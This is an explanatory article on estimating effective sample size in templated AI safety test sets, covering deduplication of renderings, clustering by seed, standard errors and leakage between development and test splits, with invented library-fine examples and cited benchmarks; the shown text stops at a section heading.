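# Effective sample size in templated safety test sets: distinct renderings, clusters and leakage between splits

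## What a templated safety test set is and what its failure rate claims

A safety test set is a collection of requests that testers send to an AI model to measure how often it does something unsafe, such as giving dangerous instructions or encouraging self-harm. A human or automatic grader marks each answer as safe or unsafe. The main result is usually the failure rate, which is the share of requests whose answers are marked unsafe. Many of these sets are templated, meaning that their builders write a small number of requests by hand and turn them into thousands by filling slots in fixed sentences or by paraphrasing. Requests made from the same original tend to get the same verdict, so a set of several thousand may provide about as much information as a few dozen unrelated requests. The amount depends on how the set was built and what the failure rate is meant to describe.

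### From seed to rendering

A seed is a request or scenario that someone writes independently of the others. Take a harmless one: how to return an overdue library book without paying the fine. A template is a fixed text with slots, which a program fills from lists of values. For the library seed it might look like this:

> OPENER + STATED ROLE + How can I return an overdue library book without paying the fine? + CLOSING LINE

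Suppose there are two openers ("Hello." and "Quick question."), four roles ("I am a student.", "I am a parent.", "I am a librarian.", "I am retired.") and four closing lines ("Keep it short.", "List the steps.", "Use plain words.", "Thank you."). Combining the seed question with one choice from each list gives a rendering, the finished text that the model receives, such as "Quick question. I am a student. How can I return an overdue library book without paying the fine? Keep it short." There are 2 × 4 × 4 = 32 such renderings. A paraphrase is also a rendering, for example "My library book is late and I would rather not pay the charge. What can I do?" Renderings that share a source, here the seed, form a cluster and tend to pass or fail together.

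The most obvious reason to use templates is cost, because good seeds need experts. MLCommons, an industry consortium, had specialists in AI safety write 725 sentence fragments for an early benchmark, and two other experts checked each one. Combining the fragments with 32 templates gave 43,090 test items, according to *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024). The number of items per fragment varied by category. The hate category had only 100 fragments but 27,250 items, because some of its templates also had a slot for the name of a protected group. The same paper says the method "is highly scalable but lacks diversity".

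Testers also want to cover many wordings, because a model that declines a plain request may comply when the user rephrases it. *SORRY-Bench* (2024) rewords each of its 440 base requests in 20 ways to reflect how real users might phrase them. For *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024), a language model rewrote base prompts in uncommon dialects or with an appeal to authority, and human experts reviewed and refined the results. The format of a question can matter as much as its wording. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, found gaps of about 5 to 20 percentage points between multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same items on most of the benchmarks tested, although the two formats were also scored differently.

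Newer sets also derive many test cases from fewer underlying items. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges the Judges?*, broke a Chinese safety policy into 269 risk points, wrote each as a question and as a statement, and applied 21 transformations to the resulting 538 queries to get 8,877 more. *SameFact* (2026) contains 300 matched pairs of safe and unsafe cases and reports alongside that figure the 43 template families and 39 scenario blocks behind them, which readers need to know to judge the figure of 300.

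### What the rate describes

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 166 rely mainly or solely on pass-or-fail proportions, typically without an interval. They advise calling such a figure an observed frequency or a sample proportion, because calling it a "probability" encourages readers to generalise. The advice is sound, but most people who quote a failure rate do want to generalise, and how far they generalise determines what counts as their sample.

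Suppose the failure rate is 4%. The narrowest claim is that the model failed on 4% of the texts in the file. A wider claim is that it would also fail on about 4% of new texts made from the same seeds with different openers and closing lines. The widest claim is that it would fail on about 4% of new requests of the same kind, made from new seeds that similar writers would produce to the same brief.

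A small example shows how the sample size depends on the claim. A tester writes ten seeds, words each one ten ways, and gives the model all 100 prompts. The model fails on all ten wordings of one seed and passes on the rest, so its failure rate is 10%.

- For these exact items, the tester has seen all hundred. Apart from any randomness in the model's answers, there is nothing left to estimate.
- For new wordings of the same seeds, the sample is the hundred wordings, ten to a seed. Within every seed all ten agreed, an eleventh would probably agree too, and 10% is a fairly secure figure.
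- For new requests, the sample is ten seeds, of which one failed. If the true share of failing requests were 10%, a fresh batch of ten seeds would contain no failing seed about 35% of the time and two or more about 26% of the time.

Statisticians describe the difference as whether the seeds are fixed or sampled. The seeds are fixed for claims about these items or about new wordings. Those claims cover only these seeds, so the selection of seeds adds no uncertainty. The seeds count as a random sample only for the claim about new requests.

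*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes a similar distinction. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the questions in the benchmark, and generalized accuracy is performance across the broader universe of similar questions. A templated set adds a middle case, in which the wordings vary but the seeds are fixed. According to *New Report*, NIST's summary of the work, intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they allow for the selection of the questions, and two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The usual formula gives needlessly wide intervals when an analyst only wants to describe the benchmark itself.

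*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats a test's questions as random draws from a hypothetical, infinite and unseen "super-population". This is an assumption, since people write seeds rather than sampling them at random. It is reasonable where several writers worked separately to a common brief. It is much weaker where one person wrote sixty variations on a favourite scenario, and no formula can correct for that.

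Even the widest claim does not cover what users will ask a deployed model. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, notes that without some assumption linking the test requests to real ones, a test with no failures puts no upper limit on the failure rate in deployment, because the harmful cases might be almost entirely among requests that the test hardly covers. Kaur also gives the example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported four flagged prompts out of 328, although the testers had sampled five answers per prompt and scored 1,640 responses. The reported figure is a rate per prompt, but users receive responses. Readers cannot calculate the rate per response because the card omits the number of harmful responses.

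### Independence and standard error

Two items are independent if knowing the outcome of one does not help predict the outcome of the other. Coin tosses are the standard example. Two paraphrases of the same request are usually not independent, because a model that fails on one is more likely to fail on the other.

Now imagine repeating a whole test many times, each time with a fresh sample of items. The failure rate would come out a little different on each occasion. The variance of the rate is the average squared distance of these results from their mean, and the standard error is the square root of the variance, which puts the spread back into percentage points. For *n* independent items and a failure rate *p*, the estimate is

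standard error = √( *p* (1 − *p*) / *n* ).

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the observed rate. Over many repetitions, about 95 in 100 such intervals contain the true rate, provided the sample is large enough and the items are independent. For the ten seeds, the standard error is 3.0 points with *n* = 100 and 9.5 points with *n* = 10. An analyst who wants to generalise to new requests but uses *n* = 100 therefore understates the uncertainty by a factor of about three.

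Items that fail together carry less information because their errors cancel less when averaged. Take two items, each with variance *v*. If they are independent, a lucky result on one often offsets an unlucky result on the other, and their average has variance *v*/2. If they always agree, the average has variance *v*, the same as a single item. Paraphrases usually fall somewhere in between. Survey statisticians call the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance the design effect.

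Kaur criticizes safety benchmarks in general for drawing their prompts from a modest number of templates and paraphrase families, so that the raw prompt count overstates the information. Some benchmark builders now acknowledge this. *BioDisclose* (2026), a test of biomedical safety, has 20 prompts for each of 24 scenarios, or 480 in total, and describes the 20 as "related observations rather than independent samples". Its main comparisons use the 24 scenario rates, not the 480 separate outcomes.

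Whether items are clustered by template can decide whether a result holds up. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026), a non-safety paper about training a small model on problems the model itself proposes, uses an exam of 889 items from 25 templates. A third round of training raised the score by an average of 5.7 points across four separate lineages of the model. With items clustered by template, the 95% interval for the gain excluded zero in only one of the four.

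### Development data and test data

A failure rate also depends on what the developers had seen before the test. Development data is everything they use beforehand to train, tune, set thresholds or choose prompts, while test data is the items they hold back for the measurement. If a developer adjusts the system prompt until the model declines every item in the test file, the resulting rate still describes those items, but it no longer reliably predicts failures on new wordings and is even less reliable for new requests.

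MLCommons built this separation into its later benchmark, *AILuminate* (2025), which has a practice set of 12,000 prompts for developers and a confidential official set of another 12,000, both drawn at random from the same pool. Suppliers could generate some prompts as variants of a seed, provided that these were "not essentially the same prompt", and they had to submit the templates along with the prompts. A record of the templates is useful because a random draw can put one variant of a seed into the practice set and another into the official set. This is a form of leakage, meaning that information about test items reaches development data.

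### A worked example: 60 seeds and 1,200 rows

An invented test set has 60 seeds. Each seed has 2 openers, 4 stated roles and 4 closing lines, as in the library example, so it has 32 possible renderings. A program draws 20 renderings per seed at random with replacement, so the same text can be drawn more than once. The file then has 60 × 20 = 1,200 rows, one per draw, including repeats. Twenty draws from 32 texts give about 15 different ones on average. In this file every seed has exactly 15, which makes 900 distinct renderings and 300 repeats.

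The model answers each row once, at temperature zero. Temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of each next word. At zero the model always takes the most likely word, so the same text should always get the same answer, and in this example it does. Real systems are slightly less consistent. MLCommons ran its v0.5 tests at a temperature of 0.01 and noted that even this was not fully deterministic.

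Temperature zero keeps the arithmetic simple, but the failure rate of the invented set then describes the model only at that setting. Miller advises against lowering the temperature merely to reduce the variance, because doing so changes the model's behaviour; in one of the paper's examples, the mean score moves from 2/3 to 3/4. At higher temperatures, a single answer to a row may differ from the model's usual answer to it. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that a single answer matched the majority verdict of 20 answers for only 92.5% of prompts.

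In the example the model fails on 48 rows, which contain 36 distinct renderings. The rate is 4.0% either way, as 48/1,200 or as 36/900. Counted as distinct renderings, the failures fall in eight seeds:

| Seeds | Failing renderings, out of 15 per seed |
|---|---|
| Eight seeds with failures | 10, 9, 6, 4, 3, 2, 1, 1 |
| The other 52 seeds | none |

The failures are far from independent. If each of the 900 renderings had failed independently with a 4% chance, about 27 seeds would have had at least one failure, but only eight did. Another rendering picked from the same seed as a failing one has a 42% chance of failing too, compared with 4% for a rendering picked from the whole file.

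There are three obvious candidates for the sample size, and the simple formula gives a different answer for each:

| Sample size | What it counts | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | rows | 0.57 points | 2.9% to 5.1% |
| 900 | distinct renderings | 0.65 points | 2.7% to 5.3% |
| 60 | seeds | 2.53 points | −1.0% to 9.0% |

A rate cannot be negative, so the lower limit in the last line suggests that the formula works poorly with so few units. All three sample sizes have drawbacks. Using 1,200 counts every repeated text as new evidence, although at temperature zero the repeat could not have produced a different result. Using 900 treats the ten failures in the worst seed as independent. Using 60 treats all the renderings of a seed as a single observation, even though five of the fifteen in the worst seed passed. Which number should go under the square root when the claim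 is about new requests of the same kind?

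## Counting distinct renderings

A repeated text adds no information at temperature zero, so an analyst first finds the repeats. In the invented set, this reduces 1,200 rows to 900 distinct renderings. The work is mostly bookkeeping, but someone has to decide which differences between two texts matter, and that decision can change the count a great deal.

### The procedure

1. Fill every slot and write out everything the model will receive, including the system prompt, earlier turns of the conversation and attachments.
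2. Copy each text and normalise the copy, which means removing differences that do not matter for this test, such as a double space. The model still gets the original.
3. Pass each normalised copy through a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a text of any length into a code of fixed length. Identical texts always get the same code, and two different texts practically never share one.
4. Count the different codes. This is the number of distinct renderings.
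5. List how many rows share each code. This is the multiplicity of the rendering.

Counting distinct finished texts catches mistakes that counting slot values would miss. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, note that one of their 298 attack scenarios still contained an unfilled template. Some prompts also include an image. *PHANTOM* (2026), a set of attacks on models that read images, includes two methods that reuse one written instruction and hide the harmful request in the picture. The written parts are about 100% similar whatever the request, so hashing only the text would count many prompts as one.

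The multiplicities matter because a rate over rows weights each text by the number of times it occurs. Suppose the 20 rows of one seed contain eleven texts that occur once, three that occur twice and one that occurs three times. The text that occurs three times then has three times the weight of a text that occurs once, purely by chance. The invented file gives 4.0% over both rows and distinct texts only because it was constructed that way. In a real file the two rates usually differ, and an analyst should report both.

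### What normalisation can merge

Every normalisation makes some texts identical that were not identical before. Whether that is right depends on the test.

| Difference removed | Usually noise | When it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Case | "Keep it short." and "KEEP IT SHORT." | "US" and "us"; tests of whether shouting changes the answer |
| Spacing | One space or two after a full stop | Letters spaced out to get past a filter; line breaks that set off a pasted document |
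| Punctuation | A missing final full stop | Quotation marks that distinguish reporting a threat from making one |
| Unicode form | "é" stored as one character or as "e" plus an accent | "10²" and "102", which some normal forms make identical |
| Numbers | Order numbers, most dates | Doses, quantities, the age of the person asking |
| Names | The name of a character in a story | Tests for bias |

Unicode, the standard that assigns a code to every character, defines several normal forms. The mildest common one, NFC, merges the two ways of storing "é". A stronger one, NFKC, also turns superscripts and full-width letters into ordinary characters, so "10²" becomes "102". Neither merges the Latin "a" with the Cyrillic letter that looks the same on screen. Such lookalikes should stay distinct if the tester added them as an attack, but they inflate the count if they came from careless copying.

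Names need the most thought, since whether to mask them depends on what the test measures. A tester who wants to know whether a model helps people evade library fines can treat "Emily" and "Fatima" as the same word, because the borrower's name is irrelevant to that question. If another tester sends the same request under both names to see whether the model treats the two borrowers differently, masking the names would merge the texts being compared. The hate category of MLCommons' v0.5 benchmark has a slot for the name of a protected group. Masking the group is reasonable for counting how many different sentences the experts wrote, but it prevents any comparison between groups.

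In the invented set, it is debatable whether texts that differ only in the stated role should count as distinct. If "I am a librarian" makes no difference to how a model should answer, an analyst could mask the role, which leaves 2 × 4 = 8 possible texts per seed and about 450 distinct texts in the file. The worked example keeps the roles because a model may well give more information to a user who claims to be a librarian. Readers who disagree can recount if each row stores one code for the exact text and another for the normalised text.

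### How many distinct texts to expect

When a program draws renderings at random with replacement, the number of distinct ones is predictable. Suppose a seed has *M* equally likely renderings and the program draws *n* times. Any one draw misses a particular rendering with probability 1 − 1/*M*. The draws are independent, so all *n* of them miss it with probability (1 − 1/*M*)ⁿ, and it turns up at least once with probability 1 − (1 − 1/*M*)ⁿ. Adding this up over the *M* renderings gives

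expected distinct renderings = *M* (1 − (1 − 1/*M*)ⁿ).

The addition is valid even though the appearances of different renderings are not independent, because the expected value of a sum is always the sum of the expected values.

For the invented set, *M* = 32 and *n* = 20. The chance that a given rendering never appears is (31/32)²⁰ = 0.530, so the expected number of distinct renderings is 32 × 0.470 = 15.04. In real draws the count would vary with a standard deviation of about 1.5, so it would be odd for every seed in a real file to have exactly 15.

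The same quantity, (1 − 1/*M*)ⁿ, is also the chance that the next draw produces a new text, and it falls quickly:

| Draws per seed | Rows in the file | Expected distinct renderings in the file | Chance that the next draw is new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 600 | 522 | 73% |
| 20 | 1,200 | 902 | 53% |
| 40 | 2,400 | 1,381 | 28% |
| 80 | 4,800 | 1,769 | 8% |
| 160 | 9,600 | 1,908 | 0.6% |

With 60 seeds and 32 renderings of each, the test set can contain at most 1,920 distinct texts. Going from 4,800 rows to 9,600 doubles the cost of running the test and adds about 140 distinct texts. Collecting all 32 renderings of a single seed takes about 130 random draws on average, whereas a program that lists the combinations generates each one once. There is rarely a good reason to draw with replacement from a template this small.

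The formula assumes that all renderings are equally likely. If a program picks some slot values more often than others, the expected number of distinct texts is lower. Paraphrases from a language model fit the formula poorly, because they have no fixed *M* and the model produces some phrasings more often than others.

*ENGTRACE* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025) applied this kind of check to a benchmark of engineering problems. The team made 15,000 draws, 100 from each of 150 templates, and skipped 549 questions that repeated an earlier one. They also dropped 35 draws whose answers fell exactly halfway between two roundings and one question already used for validation, which left 14,415. If every template had the same number of equally likely questions, 549 repeats would imply about 1,300 questions per template. But a few narrow templates may account for most of the repeats, and confirming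 this would require knowing how often each question was drawn, listed by template.

From what remained they chose 15 questions per template, 2,250 in total and all distinct, and published the SHA-256 hash of each so that others can check a regenerated copy. Even so, 61 pairs were near-duplicates, with the same wording and every number within 5% of its counterpart. Masking numbers before deduplicating was harmless in the library example but would have been a serious mistake here, because the numbers distinguish one problem from another.

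### Near-duplicates and thresholds

Hashing finds only texts that are identical after normalisation, because changing one word produces an unrelated hash. To find near-duplicates, an analyst computes a similarity for each pair of texts and chooses a threshold at which two texts count as one.

The simplest measure is Jaccard similarity, the number of different words that two texts share divided by the number that occur in either. One rendering of the library seed has "Hello.", "I am a student." and "Keep it short.", and another has "Quick question.", "I am a parent." and "List the steps." Each contains 19 different words. They share 14, and 24 occur in at least one, so the similarity is 14/24 = 0.58. Over all pairs of the seed's 32 renderings, the similarity ranges from 0.52 to 0.90. If pairs above a threshold count as the same text, the seed counts as one text at a threshold of 0.5 and as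 32 at 0.95.

Two different requests can also share more words than two phrasings of the same request. The paraphrase "My library book is late and I would rather not pay the charge. What can I do?" has a similarity of only 0.22 to the plain library question. "Hello. I am a student. How can I appeal a parking ticket? Keep it short." has a similarity of 0.45 to the library question in the same wrapping. Any threshold low enough to merge the first pair would also merge the second.

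Analysts often compare shingles, which are overlapping runs of characters or words, instead of single words, so that word order counts too. Jin and colleagues checked 200 open-ended questions about chemistry and biology using runs of eight characters from lowercased text with spaces removed. They found no exact repeats, but 38 questions were redundant at a similarity threshold of 0.80, which left 162. All 38 came from a single set of 66 questions about laboratory protocols, in which the largest group of near-copies had twelve members.

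They conclude that an interval based on 200 independent questions is too narrow by a factor of √(200/162) = 1.11. That factor fits an average in which each group counts once, but it is probably too small for an ordinary average over all 200 questions, where the group of twelve counts twelve times. If near-copies always got the same result, the ordinary average would be as uncertain as one over about 82 independent questions, and the factor would be 1.56.

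Comparing every pair of texts becomes impractical for large files. The 900 renderings form about 400,000 pairs, which a laptop handles easily, but a million texts form 500 billion. MinHash is a faster way to estimate Jaccard similarity. A program applies a random hash function to every shingle in a text and keeps only the smallest value. For two texts, the smallest value overall is equally likely to come from any shingle in their union, and the two texts' smallest values match exactly when that shingle is in both. The probability of a match therefore equals the Jaccard similarity. With 128 different hash functions, the share of matching values estimates a similarity of 0.80 to within about 0.035 (one standard error). The program can then sort texts by blocks of these values and compare only texts that match on a whole block.

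Embedding similarity is meant to compare texts by meaning. A language model turns each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, and the similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. This method can score "pay the charge" and "paying the fine" as similar, which word overlap cannot do. But a score of 0.9 may mean different things for different embedding models, and two texts that share a long template can still score as similar when their short requests differ. Removing the template before the comparison helps with the second problem.

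The grouping rule also affects the count. Texts A and B may meet the similarity threshold, and so may B and C, while A and C do not. Linking each text to any close neighbour puts all three in one group, whereas *PHANTOM* requires every pair in a group to meet the threshold, so A and C cannot share a group. It then keeps one text per group and reports the redundancy rate, which is the percentage of all prompts removed. If only exact repeats are counted, the invented file has a redundancy rate of 300/1,200, or 25%.

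### Duplication in AdvBench and HarmBench

AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful instructions, and the later HarmBench are among the most widely used safety tests. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) compared every pair of items within each set, using similarity thresholds from 0.7 to 0.99. They counted an item as duplicated if its similarity to any other item reached the threshold. Because there is no agreed threshold for high similarity, they ran the same check on equally large samples of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

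In AdvBench, over 11% of items had a near-copy at a similarity threshold of 0.99, over 45% at 0.95 and over 70% at 0.9. At 0.85, only about 11% of items were unique, compared with nearly 94% in the mathematics sample. HarmBench had much less duplication, with 16% of items duplicated at 0.85 against 3.5% in its own comparison sample. The baseline makes these figures persuasive, because an embedding model that rated all short English instructions as similar would also have rated the mathematics problems as similar.

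The share of items with duplicates is larger than the share an analyst would remove, because one item from each group of duplicates is kept. At 0.9, Golchin and Wetter were left with 207 of AdvBench's 520 items. The count depends on the rule for identifying duplicates. *HarmBench* (2024) counts only 58 unique behaviours in AdvBench, using a mixture of manual and automated comparison by meaning. That is close to the number of instructions people wrote. According to *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (2025), AdvBench's developers wrote 50 harmful instructions by hand and generated ten new samples for each.

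An average similarity over the whole file would not have revealed any of this. If 520 items fall into 52 groups of ten near-copies, fewer than 2% of all pairs lie within a group, so the near-copies barely raise the average. The low internal similarity that Kaur reports for the prompts in these benchmarks, 0.18 by word frequencies and 0.19 by embeddings, therefore doesn't rule out near-copies. Detecting them requires comparing each item with its nearest neighbours.

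Duplicates can make a model look safer or less safe, depending on whether it handles the repeated items better or worse than the others. Golchin and Wetter argue that duplication makes safety results look too good, but it had the opposite effect on Jin and colleagues' results for Claude Opus 4.5. When they counted each group of near-copies once, the share of questions on which the model produced no compliant answer rose from 23.0% (46 of 200) to 28.4% (46 of 162). The count stayed at 46, so none of those questions had a near-copy.

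### Repeated responses and repeated ratings

A file may also repeat a prompt on purpose. At temperatures above zero, a tester may sample five answers to each prompt to better estimate how often that prompt fails. Deleting these rows as duplicates would throw away information, but they don't add to the number of distinct prompts.

Suppose a tester has 100 unrelated prompts. Ten of them make the model fail half the time and the other 90 never do, so the true rate is 5%. With one answer per prompt, the standard error for a claim about new prompts is 2.2 percentage points. Five answers per prompt reduce it to 1.7, but more answers cannot bring it below 1.5 because the tester is still using the same 100 prompts. Collecting the same 500 answers from 500 unrelated prompts would have reduced it to 1.0.

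Anthropic reported four flagged prompts out of 328 for Claude 2, with five responses sampled per prompt. Kaur calculates an exact 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the rate per prompt, treating the prompts as independent. If one harmful response was enough to flag a prompt, between 4 and 20 of the 1,640 responses were harmful, a rate per response of 0.24% to 1.2%. According to the model card, about half of the sampled responses to one of the four prompts went wrong.

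Grading the same answer repeatedly helps even less. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, had seven openly available language models judge whether answers to reasoning questions matched a reference answer. Each model judged each answer ten times under each of three prompts. On the set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, ten ratings of one answer were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings, because a judge that misreads an answer once tends to misread it again.

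The correlation between two ratings of the same item, ρ, was between 0.50 and 0.93. If a single rating has variance *v*, the average of *N* ratings has variance *v*(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*N*). Only the second term shrinks as *N* grows, so even unlimited ratings are worth at most 1/ρ independent ones. With the standard grading prompt, ten ratings from the least correlated judge were worth 1.81 independent ones, and twenty would be worth 1.89, with a limit of 1.99. Majority votes have the same problem. In a simulation with ρ = 0.90, a majority of ten ratings was right 86.5% of the time, exactly as often as a single rating. The task was not safety grading, where the correlation may differ, but a tester can measure it by rating a sample of answers several times.

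A results file needs separate columns for the prompt, the response and the rating. Without them, 1,640 rows could be 1,640 prompts, 328 prompts with five responses each, or 164 responses rated ten times each.

### Distinct texts from the same request

In the invented file, each of the 900 renderings differs from every other by at least one phrase that a user might write. Deduplicating by hash removes none of them, and a word-overlap threshold of 0.95 removes none of the library renderings. However, the 900 renderings come from only 60 requests, and 15 versions of a question about avoiding a library fine cover one kind of behaviour. Gull and colleagues likewise calculated the intervals for their own benchmark by resampling its 150 templates, although all 2,250 questions were distinct. To do the same for the invented set, an analyst needs a column that records which seed produced each row.

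## Grouping renderings into clusters

In the invented set, one column of seed numbers is enough to form the clusters, because every row comes from exactly one of the 60 seeds and no two seeds ask for the same thing. Real files are often less tidy. Someone may have paraphrased a paraphrase, copied items from an older benchmark or lost the notes on where a request came from. The analyst then has to decide what counts as a common source and rebuild the clusters from partial records and the texts themselves.

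### The procedure

1. On creating an item, store the number of its seed, the number of its template and, for a paraphrase, the number of the item it rewords.
2. Link items that share a seed, and link each paraphrase to its original. Link items that share a template too, provided that the template belongs to a single request. A general-purpose wrapper such as "Hello. … Keep it short." goes around many seeds and would link the whole file.
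3. Where records are missing, search for similar texts and link the pairs above a threshold.
4. Put two items in the same cluster if any chain of links connects them. Mathematicians call the resulting groups connected components.

The usual algorithm for step 4 is union-find. Each item starts as the root of its own cluster, meaning the item that identifies the cluster. For each link, the program follows pointers from the two linked items to their roots. If the roots differ, the items are in different clusters, and the program merges the clusters by pointing one root at the other.

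Take six items:

1. "Hello. I am a student. How can I return an overdue library book without paying the fine? Keep it short."
2. "Quick question. I am a parent. How can I return an overdue library book without paying the fine? List the steps."
3. "My library book is late and I would rather not pay the charge. What can I do?"
4. "Hello. I am a student. How can I appeal a parking ticket? Keep it short."
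5. "My parking ticket is unfair and I would rather not pay the charge. What can I do?"
6. "Hello. I am a parent. How can I appeal a parking ticket? Keep it short."

According to the records, items 1 and 2 share a seed, item 3 is a paraphrase of item 2, and item 5 is a paraphrase of item 4. Item 6 has no record, but the analyst links pairs with a word overlap above 0.85. Item 6 shares 12 of 14 different words with item 4, an overlap of 0.86, so the analyst links the two.

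| Link | Reason | Change | Clusters afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | Each item is its own root | {1} {2} {3} {4} {5} {6} |
| 1 and 2 | Same seed | 2 points to 1 | {1, 2} {3} {4} {5} {6} |
| 2 and 3 | Paraphrase | The root of 2 is 1, so 3 points to 1 | {1, 2, 3} {4} {5} {6} |
| 4 and 5 | Paraphrase | 5 points to 4 | {1, 2, 3} {4, 5} {6} |
| 4 and 6 | Overlap of 0.86 | 6 points to 4 | {1, 2, 3} {4, 5, 6} |

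Processing the links in another order might leave different items as roots, but the clusters would be the same.

### Chaining

Items 3 and 5 are about different things, but they differ in only three words, so their overlap is 13/19, or 0.68. An analyst who lowered the threshold to 0.65 to catch more paraphrases would link them. All six items would then form one cluster, and a question about returning a library book would be grouped with one about appealing a parking ticket. The lower threshold would still miss the library paraphrase, whose overlap with items 1 and 2 is 0.17.

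This is chaining, in which a few weak links join unrelated clusters. It gets worse quickly as a file grows, because the number of possible false links grows with the square of the number of items. The 900 distinct renderings of the invented set include 398,250 pairs from different seeds. Suppose nobody had recorded the seeds, and a similarity search linked all the renderings of each seed correctly but also linked one in 10,000 of the pairs from different seeds. That error rate, though excellent for most purposes, would produce about 40 false links here, and each seed would be involved in 1.3 of them on average.

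In a large network with randomly placed links, one huge component appears once the average node has more than one link. It contains about 45% of the nodes at 1.3 links per node and about 91% at 2.7, the average that two errors in 10,000 would give. The share varies a lot when there are only 60 seeds. The random calculation is probably too pessimistic, because false links tend to concentrate between seeds with similar wording, and several links between the same two seeds do no more damage than one. It still shows why a threshold that looks harmless in a check of a few hundred pairs can ruin the clusters of a whole file.

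Chaining is easy to spot if the analyst runs the search at several thresholds and plots the size of the largest cluster at each one. A sudden jump usually means that false links have joined two big groups. Other signs are that a cluster contains several recorded seeds, or that some pairs of texts in it share almost no words and have no record connecting them. The analyst can then list the bridges, the links whose removal would split a cluster in two, and read those pairs first. In the merged example, only the link between items 3 and 5 connects the two topics.

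To limit chaining, an analyst can remove the shared wrapper before comparing texts, raise the threshold, or require a text to resemble most members of a group before joining it. *PHANTOM* uses the strictest version of this last requirement, in which every pair in a group must meet the threshold. Such rules should apply only to links from the similarity search. If they were applied to recorded links, they would exclude the library paraphrase, which belongs with items 1 and 2 even if they share few words.

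If some items have seed records, the analyst can also use them to calibrate the search. For each threshold, the analyst counts the linked pairs that come from the same seed and those that come from different seeds, then picks a threshold that links almost no pairs from different seeds.

### Records and similarity compared

*KinyaMed* (Bayizere, 2026) describes an attempt to build a program that sorts patients' written complaints in Kinyarwanda, the main language of Rwanda, by urgency. A generator produced 330,000 rows by adding openers, time expressions and closing lines to 165 phrases. The set used for reporting results has 17,942 rows, which come from nine sentences, and one of these supplies half of the rows. The sentences fall into five phrase groups because some describe the same medical complaint.

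Most complaints in the corpus have two phrasings, one in the patient's voice and one in a carer's. For a fever with a rash all over the body, the two phrasings have a word overlap of 0.40, below the project's near-duplicate threshold of 0.85. They also begin with different characters, because the carer's version opens with a word for the relative. Bayizere first grouped phrases by their text, putting two together if one contained the other or all of its parts in the same order. According to the project's notes, this rule left the two voices in separate groups for 60 of the 61 complaints that had both, although the repository has no script that recomputes the count. The program grouped them together only when it read the authoring record, which lists the phrases written for each complaint.

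Lowering the threshold to 0.40 would also merge the library and parking questions whenever they share a wrapper, so it would not have been a good substitute. An embedding model, which compares meaning, might handle the two voices better, but it would need to work well in Kinyarwanda.

Correct clustering depends on the program that reads the records as well as on the records themselves. The rows in this corpus did not store a seed number, so Bayizere matched each row to its phrase by text, and three bugs silently misassigned or lost rows. In the worst, the generator removed a phrase's final full stop before adding a time expression, so the phrase no longer matched its own renderings. This bug could have affected 57 of the 100 phrases written by then. The current program stops with an error if the record lists a phrase that is not in the inventory, because skipping the entry would leave related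 phrases unjoined without warning.

In the same project, a similarity search also found duplicates that the records missed. The English, French and Kiswahili sentences followed a shared list of 2,400 clinical cues, and 100 of the cues repeated others under different numbers. The author wrote the same sentence both times for 96 or 97 of them, depending on the language. A few differently worded cues also led to identical sentences, which brought the total to between 98 and 100 pairs in each language. Grouping by cue number would count each pair as two independent seeds. A similarity search across seeds, with someone reading the pairs it finds, is therefore worthwhile even when the records look complete.

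*KinyaMed* is one author's project. No clinician has validated its categories or labels, no second speaker has reviewed its phrases, and its repository gives five different totals for the number of complaints. Readers can check the overlap of 0.40 from the two texts, but they have to rely on one person's records for the judgement that the two phrasings describe one complaint.

Whether the reporting set has nine clusters or five is also debatable. Bayizere's acceptance test counts sentences and resamples them to calculate its intervals, which treats the patient's and the carer's versions as independent. For a claim about new complaints, five is the safer count, since a program that misjudges a complaint in one voice may well misjudge it in the other. With either count, the set is too small to show much about the program's accuracy, and the acceptance test does not report an accuracy figure.

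### Choosing the level

Renderings often have several layers of sources. A writer produces seeds for a harm category, each seed gets one or more templates, and each template gives many renderings. The analyst has to choose one layer to cluster by, based on what would be new if someone repeated the test. For the claim about new requests of the same kind, the seeds would be new, so the analyst groups renderings by seed.

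Grouping renderings more finely than by their common source overstates how much information the test set contains. In the Chinese policy test by Yang and colleagues, grouping by query would give two clusters per risk point, one for the question and one for the statement. Both concern the same rule, and a model that misunderstands it may fail on both. GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems, has 250 templates in three versions that differ in difficulty. As Qiu explains in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026), all of them derive from the same 100 questions. Every question has at least two templates and half have three, so the templates should be grouped by question.

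Grouping by the outermost layer also accounts for similarity within the layers inside it. *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026) clusters its results by its 22 tasks, which allows for similarity among the paraphrases, repeated runs and language framings of each task. This doesn't require all variants of a task to behave alike, and if they are nearly independent, the clustered standard error will be close to the ordinary one. According to Bayizere, the rows made from a sentence are close to a single observation when the wrappers only decorate it, but the effective sample size can be well above the number of seeds when the wrappers change the sentence's syntax, register or content.

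An analyst who isn't sure which of two nested layers matters can therefore usually cluster by the outer one, as long as enough groups remain. The estimated standard error is already somewhat unreliable with 22 groups and almost useless with two or three. That is one reason not to go straight to clustering by harm category, and the other is that a harm category usually isn't a cluster.

### Harm categories as strata

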